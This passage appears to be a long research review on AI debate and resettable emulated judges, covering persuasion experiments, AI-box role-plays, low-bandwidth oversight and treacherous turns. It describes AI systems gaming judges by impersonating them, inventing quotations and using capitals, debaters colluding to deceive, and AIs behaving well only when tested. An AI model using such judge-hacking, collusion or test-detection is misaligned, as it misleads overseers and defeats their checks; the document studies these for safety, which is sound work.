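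Two early studies found that reading debaters' arguments did not make human judges more accurate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 90 seconds with a passage and read one argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did better in later work where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

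*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes an informal debate between computer scientists in which the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. In the next debate the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. Overseers of an emulated judge could discover such a mistake by asking a saved copy of the judge to restate the question after each statement. Telling the honest debater would help, but the liar would presumably find out too.

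*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19 with 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. In each of 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true. They cited sources, and the judge could question them. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right.

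| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a correct judgment into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it. The judge abandoned the right answer in about half of them. This is a good reason not to treat a copy that has heard only one side as a judge, and to use that copy's verdict mainly for comparison.

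Judges in that experiment typically took part in several debates, so trust or suspicion could carry over. Carro and colleagues gave each of their 507 participants only one session. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each writing three turns of up to 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%.

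The improvement is real, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is only a little better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues found that when several people's verdicts were combined by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate added nothing, so the overseers of the grid plan lose little by keeping their judges apart. To get the benefit of voting, they would need saved states of several different engineers.

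*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparisons that saved states would allow. The researchers generated debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the arguments for either the true or the false accusation to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon or making them longer, and left the other side's arguments unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one version. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

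The four kinds of rewriting had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but none of these effects was statistically significant alone. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, which probably made the effect larger. More importantly, the opponent could not respond to the rewriting. In a live debate, Bob could tell the judge that Alice was hiding a weak argument behind jargon, and the theory of debate relies on him doing so. The experiment shows that an opponent's presence isn't enough to protect the judge if the opponent doesn't answer the trick.

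### The conditions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. The sketch concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company, and its argument depends on four claims.

- Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
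- When both play those strategies, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
- Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim requires evidence that the AI isn't avoiding winning strategies during training so that it never learns to use them, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. The second requires human judgments without large systematic errors, and a form of debate in which neither side can win with an argument too complicated to check. The last restricts the method to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes do little harm. This rules out a decision on whether to replace a national grid's software, because one wrong approval could cause serious harm.

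This plan also uses resets, but it resets the AI's datacentre. The AI works there with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and loses everything else when its overseers reset the datacentre. The reset makes it harder for the AI to spread sabotage across several papers. The overseers use a paper only if it passes every one of several debates.

The judge in the sketch is a model trained to imitate human judgments. In the comments, Wei Dai worried that debaters could ask it questions so unfamiliar that it would no longer answer as people would, or that people would answer badly too. An emulation might avoid the first problem, since it would react as the person would, but it wouldn't help with the second. It could still make systematic errors easier to measure, because the overseers could run the engineer through thousands of debates with known answers without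 her getting tired or recognising the pattern.

Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would explain difficult truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. A defender of the sketch replied that this is uncertain and needs testing with better debaters. The defender was hopeful because an AI can lose a debate that narrows to a single disputed claim through one inconsistency or manipulative move, whereas in an ordinary debate it can hide the move among many other claims.

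That reply seems right about inconsistencies, which Bob can show the judge side by side. It is less convincing about manipulation, because the judge has to recognise it when Bob points it out. Resets would reveal some debates in which Alice and Bob are both manipulating the judge, because the verdict would keep swinging or would depend on who spoke last. But if Alice is slightly better at manipulation throughout, the verdict could settle in her favour and look like the result of a good debate.

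### Debaters that cooperate

All the comparisons between copies assume that Bob is trying to win. Suppose he has noticed the timing conflict but objects only to the cost of the new software. Approval might go from 30% to 50% after Alice's opening, fall to 44%, rise to 72%, and finish at 70%. If Bob opens instead, it might finish at 71%. The overseers would see a verdict that settles and doesn't depend on who speaks first, but every fresh copy of the engineer would miss the conflict because neither AI mentioned it.

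The zero-sum payoff is supposed to prevent this, since Bob gives up a win by keeping quiet. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs when both seem honest, but warned that the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. They also pointed out that an AI able to tamper with the debate software could arrange for both sides to win. A commenter on the safety case suggested that the AIs might value escaping human control more than winning and cooperate to deceive the judge and the people who set up the game.

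UK AISI proposes looking for better strategies that a debater isn't using. If Bob could have won by mentioning the switches, further training should teach him to do so, and a large jump in his success would suggest he had been holding back. The institute acknowledges that it doesn't know whether such checks will work.

Using different AI systems for Alice and Bob might make cooperation harder, but the debaters should also be equally capable, or the stronger one can tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Two copies of one system are equally capable, but because they reason in the same way, they may both decide to keep quiet without exchanging any message, and resetting them wouldn't prevent that.

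### Flaws hidden among too many steps

Honest debaters can fail too. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate how a dishonest debater can hide a mistake with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know has smaller prime factors, although nobody has published them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these steps must be false. The honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, so she can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. They don't think this example would fool a judge, but they could build less obvious ones for all the physics questions they studied.

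In their recipe, the debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right but has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, asserts it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, at least one of ten claims will be false 99.9% of the time. But an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, so length alone doesn't identify a dishonest one.

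Saving the engineer after each statement doesn't help much, because no single statement has to move the verdict far. A short window doesn't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is false and she checks ten at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. Her copies could check all 1,000, at two minutes each, in about 33 hours of simulated time. But as Barnes and Christiano observe, overseers who can check every step don't need a debate. Checking a billion steps at that rate would take about 3,800 simulated years.

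Checking every step also requires a very accurate judge. If the engineer wrongly rejects 1% of true steps, she will reject about ten steps in a sound 1,000-step argument, and about eleven if one of the steps is false. Giving the same steps to more copies of her won't correct mistakes that come from her training.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the rules of the debate instead. Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each claim is true rather than having to find the false one. The scoring is meant to stop Alice from gaining by hiding an error where Bob can't find it. UK AISI based its safety case on this version of debate. This version works only for questions where small changes in Bob's probabilities don't change the final answer, and otherwise returns no answer.

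## When a single exposure is enough to mislead the judge

Every test so far assumes that the overseers finish the test before they act on a verdict. Suppose instead that the engineer's approval goes straight to the control room. She finishes reading the forty pages and approves the plan at 4:00, technicians start installing the software at 4:05, and the overseers reset her at 4:10. The next copy knows nothing about the plan, but the new software is already running.

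A single-exposure attack is material that misleads the judge in one exposure, before any reset. It is one form of what Carro and colleagues call "judge hacking", in which an AI learns to exploit the biases and prior beliefs of the people who judge it. Resets hinder judge hacking that takes many exposures, but they do nothing against an argument that works the first time. They also guarantee that the next copy of the judge will be just as vulnerable to that argument.

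### Errors that copies share

An obvious remedy is to ask more than one copy. Paul Christiano considered this for groups of copies of himself. He supposed that each copy would almost always be honest and helpful, but that on one day in a million it might feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed. Reliability amplification means combining copies so that a rare lapse almost never decides what the group does. Christiano thought this was probably possible, because even a large group is very unlikely to contain two copies that lapse at once.

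Some situations would make every copy misbehave. If a clever argument convinces one copy to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies will convince all ten. Christiano treated making a group harder to attack than any of its members as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. He was worried about copies that turn against the people they work for, but the distinction applies equally to copies that sincerely approve a dangerous plan.

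Suppose 11 copies of the engineer judge a dangerous grid plan and the majority decides. If each copy wrongly approves it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least six approve is

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11.

| Chance that one copy is wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong |
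|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 99.97% |

If each copy errs 10% of the time because her attention slips, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if the AI's argument has a 90% chance of swaying each copy, the majority is wrong 99.97% of the time, so the vote makes the attack more reliable than it would be against a single engineer.

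The AI only has to convince a majority of the copies. An argument that raises each copy's chance of approving from 40% to 60% raises the chance that a majority approves from 25% to 75%.

The overseers could require all 11 copies to approve. An argument that sways each copy 90% of the time would then succeed only 31% of the time, since 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. But an argument that sways each copy 99% of the time would still succeed 90% of the time. The rule would also block 69% of good plans if the engineer approves good plans 90% of the time. Eleven different engineers would be harder to sway than 11 copies of one.

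### What the unexposed copy still reveals

The AI's pages can't sway a copy that never reads them. If 10 of 11 exposed copies approve the plan but only 1 of 11 unexposed copies does, the overseers know that something in those two hours changed the engineer's mind. A strong attack is easier to detect this way than a weak one.

Comparing the copies' verdicts helps only if the overseers do it before acting. It needn't take longer than getting a single verdict, since all the copies can run at once if there are enough computers. But the AI might give the overseers a reason to hurry, for example by warning that the old software will fail tonight. They could decide beforehand that nobody acts on an exposed copy's verdict until the unexposed copies have answered too, but they would have to accept that such a warning might occasionally be true.

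Someone who hasn't been exposed also has to read the result. If an exposed copy writes a page explaining why she approved, an overseer who reads it gets the AI's argument second-hand from a person he trusts, and he can't be reset. It is safer to let each copy send out only a yes or a no, because then the worst she can do is give the wrong answer.

The overseers then have two numbers but no explanation for the difference between them. Good arguments change minds too, so the difference justifies pausing rather than refusing. If the overseers rejected every plan that changed the engineer's mind, they would hear only what she already thought. Technicians can check individual claims against the equipment without reading the AI's case for the plan. But if the case is persuasive because of how the claims fit together, someone eventually has to read the whole case.

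### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence of how much one exposure can do is a series of role-plays that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer who doubted that any AI could talk its way out played the gatekeeper, who could release it. They communicated by text for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers in 2002 let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums of money, won one, lost two, and stopped.

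This is weak evidence about AI. There were five games, the gatekeepers were volunteers, and a person played the AI. The players agreed not to reveal what they said, so nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to a good argument, to pressure, or to something about the game itself. Releasing an imaginary AI also harms nobody. The games do suggest that being sure you will refuse is a poor guide to whether you will.

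The engineer's position is harder than a gatekeeper's in one respect. A gatekeeper can win by typing "no" for two hours without considering anything the AI writes. The engineer's job is to approve good plans and reject bad ones, so she has to take the AI's argument seriously.

Irving and colleagues, citing Yudkowsky, warned that a sufficiently strong misaligned AI might use text to convince someone to do dangerous things. They believed a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough for such a "mind hack". They gave no experimental evidence for this, and a forty-page text contains well over a thousand sentences.

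### What one conversation does to people

There is now much better evidence about ordinary persuasion by AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. In the average condition, these conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

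In the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position argued to them, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

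Most of this effect eventually faded. When the researchers contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This is somewhat reassuring for elections, but it doesn't help an emulated judge who gives her verdict as soon as she finishes reading, because the overseers get her opinion when the effect is largest.

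The engineer's verdict is also an action with consequences, and people's actions may be harder to change than the beliefs they report. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names or to give money. To compare AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

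An AI can persuade people even when they notice that it is trying to. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on whether it was trying to persuade them. When the researchers treated one question as a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, a single conversation with the persuasive chatbot still shifted the result by 21 percentage points.

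The AI also doesn't seem to need unusual tricks. Akbulut and colleagues gave two versions of a model the same hidden goal, but told only one to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. On public policy, that version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the other in 8.8%, but the two didn't differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs or behaviour.

The amount of information matters more. In the contest with human persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An expert on power grids should do better on her own subject, but she has only two hours to assess the many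 claims in forty pages.

Some of this influence may be good for people. Hewitt and colleagues did not instruct their models to persuade, yet 44% of participants reported that a conversation of about ten minutes had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in earlier gatherings where citizens heard from experts and debated the same proposals.

### How far this is from a superhuman persuader

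In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted that many people, possibly including himself, would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes him and argues that the AI systems that beat experts at persuasion in studies have not proved as persuasive outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. He sets out a rough scale of persuasive ability, from the median person through the median professional and the best humans alive to superhuman, and stresses that it is hard to tell where current systems fall on it.

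One reason for the gap is that people outside a study can ignore a chatbot or change the subject. Velez and colleagues found that their quietly persuasive chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. This should give the overseers little reassurance, because they have asked the engineer to read all forty pages carefully, which makes her much more like a paid participant than someone using a chatbot at home.

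Still, no experiment has found anything like an argument that sways 90% of people whatever the facts. After talking with an AI that outperformed world champions, 52% of people who had opposed its position didn't support it. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Multiplying a model's training compute by ten added about 1.6 points. They note that influential theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be moved, though data from the experiments can't show where those limits lie.

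A persuader with less than superhuman skill can mislead a judge who is already close to undecided. Suppose the 21-point shift in the basic income vote carried over to each copy of the engineer. If 10% of copies would have approved a dangerous plan anyway, about 30% now would, and the majority of 11 would be wrong 8% of the time. If 40% would have approved it anyway, about 60% now would, and the majority would be wrong about 75% of the time. The shift is an average over thousands of people on a political question, so it may be far too large or too small for one engineer and a technical plan. But the calculation suggests that the overseers should worry about close cases before irresistible arguments.

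The experiments also provide little evidence about an AI that can practise on the person it has to convince. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and had it choose among at least 12 drafts at every turn. This added 2.3 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. Telling the models about a participant's opinions and background never added more than one point. These gains were small, but the second model was trained on conversations with other people.

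A fixed saved state would allow a much more thorough search. Suppose one draft in a million sways the engineer for no good reason. An AI that learns how she reacted to 1,000 drafts has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a draft, while one that learns how she reacted to ten million is almost certain to find one. This can happen without the AI intending an attack, because if developers train it to win her approval, the training will favour whatever text gets that approval, including text that triggers a flaw in her judgment.

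The AI might also learn what the engineer knows and values. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, o3 needed this kind of knowledge to persuade the rational program, and a single well-chosen message could be enough. So the overseers have good reason to keep the saved state secret and to limit how many of her verdicts the AI sees.

### Showing each copy very little

If an attack could fit in forty pages, the overseers could show each copy less. Irving and colleagues suggest keeping each statement in a debate so short that a mind hack would take many statements. The opponent would then have a chance to point out the attempt before it succeeded.

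The 2026 contest with human persuaders gives some idea of what shortening does. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and delayed each reply by 92 seconds, as was typical of the debaters, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI lost its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it, but it was still as persuasive as they were, and they had moved people 9.7 points.

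Much shorter text keeps most of the persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments, some people read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message alone had roughly two-thirds of a conversation's effect. Cutting the forty pages to one would therefore not be enough, and it would also remove most of what the engineer needs to judge the plan.

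Christiano proposed a far tighter limit. In discussions of his work, a high-bandwidth overseer is a person who can read a long document for 15 minutes to a day, and a low-bandwidth overseer is one who sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano felt fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ (100 million) possible inputs and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where attacks would start to appear between those sizes.

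A set of 10⁸ inputs is only large enough to cover every two-word phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary, or about ten words of ordinary, predictable English. A set of 10³⁰ covers phrases of about seven words from the same vocabulary, or 38 words of ordinary English. The short sentence that Irving and colleagues thought was probably safe falls in the range where Christiano was unsure. A word limit alone is a weak restriction, because an AI that may choose any ten words from that vocabulary can send 10⁴⁰ different messages. The overseers therefore have to set the list of permitted inputs themselves.

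A fixed list lets the overseers test every input beforehand. At 30 seconds per input, showing 10⁸ inputs to copies of the engineer takes about 95 years of simulated time, or three and a half days with 10,000 copies running at once. Christiano estimated that ten living people working full time would get through about two million inputs a year. But he expected testers who looked for weak points to find attacks ten to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

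Resets are essential to this kind of check. If the engineer remembered one input when she saw the next, the overseers would have to test every pair, and 10¹⁶ pairs would take about 19 billion simulated years. Starting every copy from the same saved state keeps the number of tests at 10⁸. The overseers would still need some way to recognise a bad response. Once they had recorded her answer to every permitted input, they could replace her with a lookup table of those answers, which no argument could change.

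### Cutting a task into safe pieces

A judge who sees ten words at a time can't review a grid plan alone. Christiano proposes that many copies of the judge divide the question into smaller ones, divide those again, and combine the answers. A copy can pass part of the plan to another copy without looking at it. One copy might receive only the question "Is six greater than four?" She doesn't know that the numbers are the backup's delay and the safety switches' time limit, and the question is too short for anyone to use it to flatter or exhaust her.

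Security amplification works on this plan if the smallest questions the group needs are simpler than the simplest attack on one person. Christiano tentatively measured a question's complexity as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who generates questions at random would produce Q. With logarithms to base 10, a question that turns up once in 10⁸ tries has a complexity of 8. He was certain that this wasn't the right definition and hoped someone would find a better one.

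By this measure, a smaller question is simpler if it could have come from many larger ones. "When did this happen?" could come up while someone investigates the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu, so it reveals little about either. Christiano calculated that if every question splits into 16 parts, each part has to lose about five bits of information. Someone who sees the part should have at most a one in 32 chance of guessing which larger question it came from. An attack tailored to the engineer would have to survive this loss at every step.

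Some tasks can't be divided this way without losing quality. Wei Dai gave the example of translation. A person who speaks French and English can translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, but the group has to work without anyone reading the whole sentence. Christiano accepted that the quality would fall, and that after enough division the group might not know French at all and could only suggest consulting a dictionary.

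The engineer has this kind of knowledge. After a career in grid control, a plan may look wrong to her before she can name the fault, and this is a large part of why the overseers wanted her instead of a checklist. If each copy sees only two numbers, none of them can get that impression. The copies can easily check for the timing conflict in small pieces once somebody thinks to compare the two settings, but the whole group could miss a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

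Some tasks that seem to depend on seeing everything at once can still be divided. Christiano played a game in which two people argued about what was in a picture that the judge couldn't see. One might say that it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend that by describing the lines that formed an ear. If their disagreement came down to a single pixel, the judge could look at that pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, but he had played only three rounds. Pictures also consist of pixels that anyone can check, whereas no single dial reading can settle whether a grid plan is wise.

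A group can also go wrong when nobody has misled any of its members. Suppose one copy works out what the overseers value and another finds the plan that best satisfies that description. Both steps look harmless, but if the description is slightly off, the group will search hard for a plan that exploits the error. Another researcher in these discussions doubted that a low-bandwidth overseer could compete with less restricted systems at all. The restriction lets the overseers inspect the judge's every response, but it may take away most of her expertise.

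### Attacks that wait for the real decision

Irving and colleagues hoped that the first successful mind hacks in a debate would be noticeable. For instance, an AI learning to use them might suddenly start winning every debate in which it spoke first. They added that this wouldn't catch a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until its first successful attack frees it from control, leaving the overseers no earlier failures to learn from.

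The same problem limits what the overseers can learn from practice cases. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 honest grid plans while it believes it is being tested, and the engineer judges them well. The overseers learn how she handles honest plans, but not how she would handle the one plan that the AI wrote to mislead her, because the practice cases included no plans of that kind.

One defence is to make practice cases hard to distinguish from real ones. Suppose the overseers set 99 practice cases for every real one, and the AI notices a detail that appears in 90% of real cases and 5% of practice cases. When it sees the detail, the chance that the case is real is only about 15%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 × 99) ≈ 0.15. An AI that fears being caught would probably hold back. If the detail appears in only one practice case in 1,000, the chance rises to about 90%.

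For a national grid, the second situation seems more likely. A country replaces its control software perhaps once in a generation, and a convincing practice case would need years of consistent measurements, correspondence and news. The overseers can keep information from the emulated engineer more easily than from the AI, because they control everything she sees.

A counterfactual test on the actual forty pages avoids part of the problem, because the overseers test the same text they will act on.

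If the pages won the engineer over completely, however, a copy of her might decide to help the AI by answering cautiously in a comparison and approving the plan only when her verdict counted. To prevent this, the overseers can give every exposed copy the same instructions and draw lots afterwards to decide whose verdict counts. A copy that hides her change of mind might then be the one chosen, which would make her cautious answer the final verdict.

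Drawing lots doesn't help if the text affects its final readers differently from the copies. The pages might have no effect on a copy of an engineer saved last autumn but a large effect on a board member who has since lived through a blackout. If the overseers plan to show the pages to the utility's twelve board members after the engineer approves them, each member's first reading will also be a single exposure, and nobody can reset the members afterward.

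## What language-model judges show, since they already start fresh each time

A language model, unlike the utility's board members, starts every new conversation from the same state. A frozen language-model judge scores another AI's output using fixed weights, the numbers set by training, and keeps no memory between verdicts. Its weights serve as the saved state, and each conversation is one exposure. It is the nearest existing thing to a resettable judge, though it doesn't emulate anybody. It is also easy to copy, and AI developers use judges like it to train other models. Their experiments show what happens when the same judge scores an AI tens of thousands of times without remembering earlier attempts.

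A language model can give different verdicts from the same starting state, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked five models how far they agreed with the same claims. Llama 3.3 70B's first answer matched its most common answer 75% of the time, compared with 16% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers therefore often average several verdicts, as the overseers would with copies of the engineer.

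### What a new conversation erases

Language models can change their stated views a great deal within one conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models argue for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model set out to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, the figure rose to 72.7%. A new conversation would erase these changes, because the models' weights stayed the same.

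Resets prevent less persuasion when it happens early. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. Bozdag and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier and found that several attempts persuaded more than one did, but that most persuaders had their largest effect in the first two attempts. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), 82.5% of the smallest model's changes in belief occurred at the first persuasive message. Shorter exposures would therefore have prevented some of the persuasion in these studies, but probably less than half in the weakest models.

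### Training against a judge that never changes

The persuader in these studies could not learn from one conversation to the next. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, tested a persuader that could. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, here called the solver, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed.

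The judge assessed each solution eight times independently, deciding each time whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and training made it produce more of the kinds of solution that earned high rewards. Working alone, the judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge, like the engineer, was assessing work by something more capable than itself. The team knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

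With only the judge to satisfy, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became a worse guide to the truth. The team measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. The result is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

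In an invented example, 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.58. If the solver later learns to write so that the judge accepts 74 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones, approvals rise from 80 to 96 but the coefficient falls to 0.24. Anyone who saw only the approvals would think the solver had improved.

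The solver's most common trick was to add commentary impersonating the judge. About 90% of its outputs did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge began every assessment in the same state as on the first day of training, so the deterioration came entirely from what the solver had learned to write.

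The team then added a critic, which read each solution and argued that it was wrong before the judge decided. The same model played and trained in both roles. The critic's reward was the share of verdicts that went against the solver. The judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

| What the solver trained against | Peak accuracy on new problems |
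|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. The comparison uses three training runs without the critic, four with it, and one with the true answers. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

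That accuracy didn't collapse matters more than the two extra points. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that works only if training stops at the peak isn't much use.

### The critic learns to fool the judge

In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The team fixed this by penalising critiques that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked, but the team warns that the limits may keep the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly. A critic could easily explain the timing conflict in the grid plan in 50 words, but might need more than 150 to explain a fault that depends on how ten settings interact.

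Even with the limits, the critic didn't become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, since agreeing with the solver earned it no reward. According to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic flaw.

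The team can tolerate some of this because it discards the critic after training and keeps only the solver. The post compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The overseers of the grid plan can tolerate less, because they will act on the engineer's verdict and a critic that wrongly talks her out of a good plan does real damage.

A weaker judge was easier to fool. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to under 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver was allowed to reply, its accuracy rose nearly to the level it had reached under the normal judge with a single critique, but its replies were full of capitals and accusations too. The extra round improved the verdicts even though both sides behaved so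 badly, which is a little worrying because it is hard to say why it worked or when it would stop working.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a similar concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind team suspects that the problems were too easy, which led the researchers to restrict the solver's reasoning artificially. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with a single adviser and found that debate helped only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

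*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that models trained in prover-estimator debate, the version meant to prevent obfuscated arguments, exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The paper's data give this claim little support. The models were very small and the prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment mostly shows that models this small are hard to train this way.

An AI can also come to exploit a judge without any training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems. The group then calculated the effect of drawing up to 20 of them and keeping the one that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, drawing more solutions made the chosen one more convincing to the judge but less likely to be right. On visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic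 restored most of the lost accuracy on the programming problems, and also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. With so few problems, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from better critiques.

### The judge forgets, but the AI keeps what worked

In DeepMind's experiment, every verdict came from a judge that had never seen the solver's tricks. The solver's weights still retained those tricks, because each training step strengthened whatever had just earned a reward. Resetting an emulated judge removes the effects of her past interactions with an AI, but it doesn't erase what the AI learned from them.

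Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out which of a judge's flaws an AI will exploit first. Some language-model judges accept certain meaningless answers to mathematics problems as correct. Training can reinforce such an answer only if the AI happens to produce it and the judge happens to accept it. The expected number of rewarded tries in each training step, which they call the flaw's exposure, is

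exposure = N × p × a

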